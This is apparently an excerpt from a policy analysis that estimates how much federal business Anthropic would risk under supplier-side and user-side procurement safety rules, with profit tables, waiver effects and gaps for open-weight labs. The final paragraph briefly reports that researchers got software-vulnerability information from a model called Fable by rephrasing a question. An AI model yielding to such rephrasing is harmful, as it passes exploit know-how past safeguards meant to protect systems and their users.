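The value of m can be taken from Anthropic's gross margin, which PitchBook (2026) estimated at about 44 percent in the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for an AI lab are mainly computing costs. It is a better measure here than operating margin, which also subtracts costs, such as research, that the lab would still have without federal business.

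The true value of m could be lower or higher. In the third quarter, Anthropic was buying short-term computing capacity that cost "significantly more" than its long-term supply. If it lost a customer, it could drop some of that expensive capacity, so it would lose less profit than the average suggests. In the longer run, it could lose more. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, while its customers can leave at any time. If Anthropic had to keep paying for computers that nobody was using, nearly all the lost revenue would be lost profit.

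### Anthropic under a supplier-side rule

Suppose the condition requires a lab to test its commercial models before release. If F is $500 million and m is 44 percent, Anthropic would lose $220 million in profit a year by refusing.

There is no good estimate of the cost of complying, so suppose it is $50 million a year. Suppose also that Anthropic loses only 10 percent of its commercial revenue while a major new model is delayed, because customers can still use the older models. Its commercial revenue is about $183 million a day, so each day of delay would cost it about $18 million in revenue and about $8 million in profit.

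| Condition | Cost of complying (C) | Lost commercial profit (L) | Total | Accept, to keep $220 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that cause no delay | $50 million | None | $50 million | Yes |
| Tests that delay one release by 14 days | $50 million | $113 million | $163 million | Yes |
| Tests that delay one release by 30 days | $50 million | $242 million | $292 million | No |
| Restrictions that cost 2 percent of commercial revenue | $50 million | $594 million | $644 million | No |

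On these assumptions, Anthropic would accept a delay of up to 21 days a year. If a delay cost only 5 percent of commercial revenue, the limit would be 42 days. The limit covers all of a year's releases, so a lab that would accept a two-week delay for one major model might refuse if it released two.

The timing of government testing can therefore matter as much as its cost. In this example, if the government made its voluntary 30 days of early access compulsory, and they began after Anthropic had finished its own tests, the delay would cost Anthropic more than its federal business is worth. If the government and Anthropic tested the model at the same time, there might be no delay.

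A permanent restriction is much harder to impose this way, because Anthropic would refuse any that cost it more than about 0.6 percent of its commercial revenue. A security condition is more promising. Private customers are unlikely to leave a lab for protecting its model weights, so the lost commercial revenue, L, would be close to zero.

### Anthropic under a user-side rule

Under a user-side rule, F would include what Anthropic earns from banks, manufacturers, software companies and other customers that hold federal contracts, even if they use Claude only for private work.

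Nobody seems to have published that figure, but it can be roughly estimated. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Eighty percent of $68 billion is $54.4 billion a year. The rest of the estimate depends on two assumptions about how much of this comes from federal contractors and how much of their spending would end.

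| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business revenue that comes from federal contractors | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of that revenue Anthropic would lose | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Revenue lost per year | $6.8 billion | $13.6 billion | $40.8 billion |
| Profit lost per year, at 44 percent | $3.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $18.0 billion |

The contractor share could be high because Anthropic's business customers include many large companies, which often have at least one federal contract. Eight of the ten largest American companies by revenue pay for its services, and by early April 2026 more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year each. But some of its customers are foreign companies that never sell to the US government.

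The second assumption's range of 50 to 100 percent comes from Anthropic's forecast for customers connected with the Pentagon. The lower end is more realistic for a rule covering all federal contractors. An aircraft maker that depends on military orders would stop using Claude, but a retailer that occasionally sells office supplies to an agency might give up those sales instead.

These estimates can be roughly checked against a forecast Anthropic made in March. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, expected the government's actions to reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", after allowing for how strictly each customer might interpret them. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, or about $19 billion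 a year. If "multiple billions" meant $2 billion to $4 billion, Rao was forecasting a loss of about 11 to 21 percent, close to the low and middle estimates of 10 and 20 percent of current revenue. The comparison is imperfect because the ban Rao was describing covered only military contractors, not all federal contractors, and his forecast included lost sales to agencies.

In the middle case, Anthropic would risk 27 times as much profit under the user-side rule as under the supplier-side rule. It would accept a condition that cost it up to about 20 percent of its commercial profit, compared with 0.6 percent under the supplier-side rule. The user-side rule could also influence a lab that had never sold to the government, if enough of its customers had.

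But much of the cost would fall on those customers. Figma, which makes design software, used Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies. In May 2026 it warned investors that the dispute between Anthropic and the government could hurt its federal sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Under a user-side rule, if Anthropic chose not to comply, a company like Figma would have to replace Claude in its private business too, even though only Anthropic could make that choice.

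A lab could also lose business with companies the rule didn't cover. Anthropic's executives told the court that the Pentagon dispute had disrupted negotiations with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million combined. One financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract because of "the situation". These customers were reacting to a public fight with the administration, so a law that applied equally to every lab might alarm them less.

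Such a severe penalty might also be difficult to use. Officials could hesitate to make thousands of contractors stop using a popular model just because its developer filed a test report late. Congress could reduce this problem by giving contractors several months to switch, and by prohibiting a model only after its developer has had a chance to correct the violation.

### Why profit doesn't explain everything

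Anthropic's behavior in February 2026 doesn't fit a model based only on profit. It refused Hegseth's terms even after he warned its executives, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, that it would lose more than the Pentagon's business. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said he would also stop Anthropic from working with other agencies and with anyone affiliated with his department.

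One explanation is that Anthropic didn't expect the threat to hold up. After Hegseth announced the contractor ban, the company told customers that he lacked the statutory authority to impose it. A lab could not dismiss a ban so easily if Congress had enacted it.

Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to money. It argued that giving up the restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, including the responsible development of AI. Such a company might accept an expensive safety condition it considered sensible and refuse a cheap one it considered harmful. Other labs have different owners and aims, so Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence of what they would do.

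Federal business may also be worth more to a lab than this year's sales suggest. In March, Anthropic projected that its public sector business would grow to several billion dollars a year within five years. If it reached $3 billion, the profit at stake would be about $1.3 billion at the same margin. That growth would give the government more influence only if federal sales grew faster than commercial sales, because a larger commercial business would also make delays more expensive. A public break with the government can also hurt private sales. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

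### How much the government needs the labs

The threat to exclude a lab is credible only if agencies can manage without it, and in early 2026 the Pentagon would have struggled to manage without Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. Semafor reported that the military had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that an analyst expected removing it to be "painful".

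The Pentagon then found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", as Vincent reported. The agreements made it much easier for the Pentagon to exclude any one lab, although the eight companies are not equal substitutes for Claude, since Nvidia is best known for chips and Oracle for databases and cloud computing.

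Other officials still wanted Anthropic's models. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon officially considered the company a supply chain risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) quotes the Energy Department's top technology official, who said "everybody wants" Claude. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through a reseller in May and July, while a court injunction blocked Trump's ban on using it.

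This demand would create pressure for waivers. If the best model for finding software vulnerabilities failed a safety condition, the agencies that defend government networks would have a strong argument for keeping it. Officials granted Part B waivers for foreign phone networks because some contractors had no alternative, and there could likewise be no alternative to a uniquely capable AI model.

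A lab that expects a waiver has less reason to comply. If Anthropic thought it had a 50 percent chance of a waiver from the supplier-side rule, its expected loss from refusing would fall from $220 million to $110 million. That is less than the $163 million cost of the 14-day delay, so Anthropic would no longer accept the delay. Under the user-side rule, with the same chance of a waiver, it would still expect to lose about $3 billion by refusing in the middle case.

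Congress could limit this effect by making waivers short and narrow. For example, a waiver could let an agency keep using a model in an essential operation for six months while the model's developer remained ineligible for new contracts. The agency would have time to find a replacement, and the developer would still lose business.

If one lab fails to meet the condition, the agency can buy from the others, but if all the leading labs fail, it has to either waive the condition or do without the best models. The labs wouldn't have to coordinate for this to happen, because each could see that the government was unlikely to exclude them all.

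### Companies that a purchasing rule can't influence

A supplier-side rule has no effect on labs that don't want federal contracts, because F is zero. These include many foreign labs and companies that sell only to consumers. A user-side rule would influence some of them through their customers, but not a Chinese lab that sells mainly in China or an American app developer whose users pay for personal subscriptions.

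Publishers of freely downloadable models are also hard to influence. DeepSeek earns nothing directly when an American company downloads its weights and runs them on its own servers, so it would lose little if federal contractors stopped doing so. A user-side rule could still make those contractors stop using the model, but everyone else could keep their copies.

Some publishers of open weights do have federal business to lose. Nvidia, for example, releases open-weight models and has one of the May agreements with the Pentagon. A purchasing rule could lead such a company to test a model before publishing it.

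These gaps could weaken the rule even for the labs it covers. If safety conditions delayed commercial models or made them less useful, companies without federal contracts could switch to open-weight alternatives. The more easily they could switch, the more profit a lab would lose by complying.

The government has more direct ways to restrict an American lab. In June 2026 it imposed an export control on Anthropic's Fable model. According to media reports described by Fortune (2026), Amazon researchers had obtained information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question and had taken their findings to the White House. An export control applies whether or not a lab sells to the government, so a lab can't escape it by giving up federal contracts.
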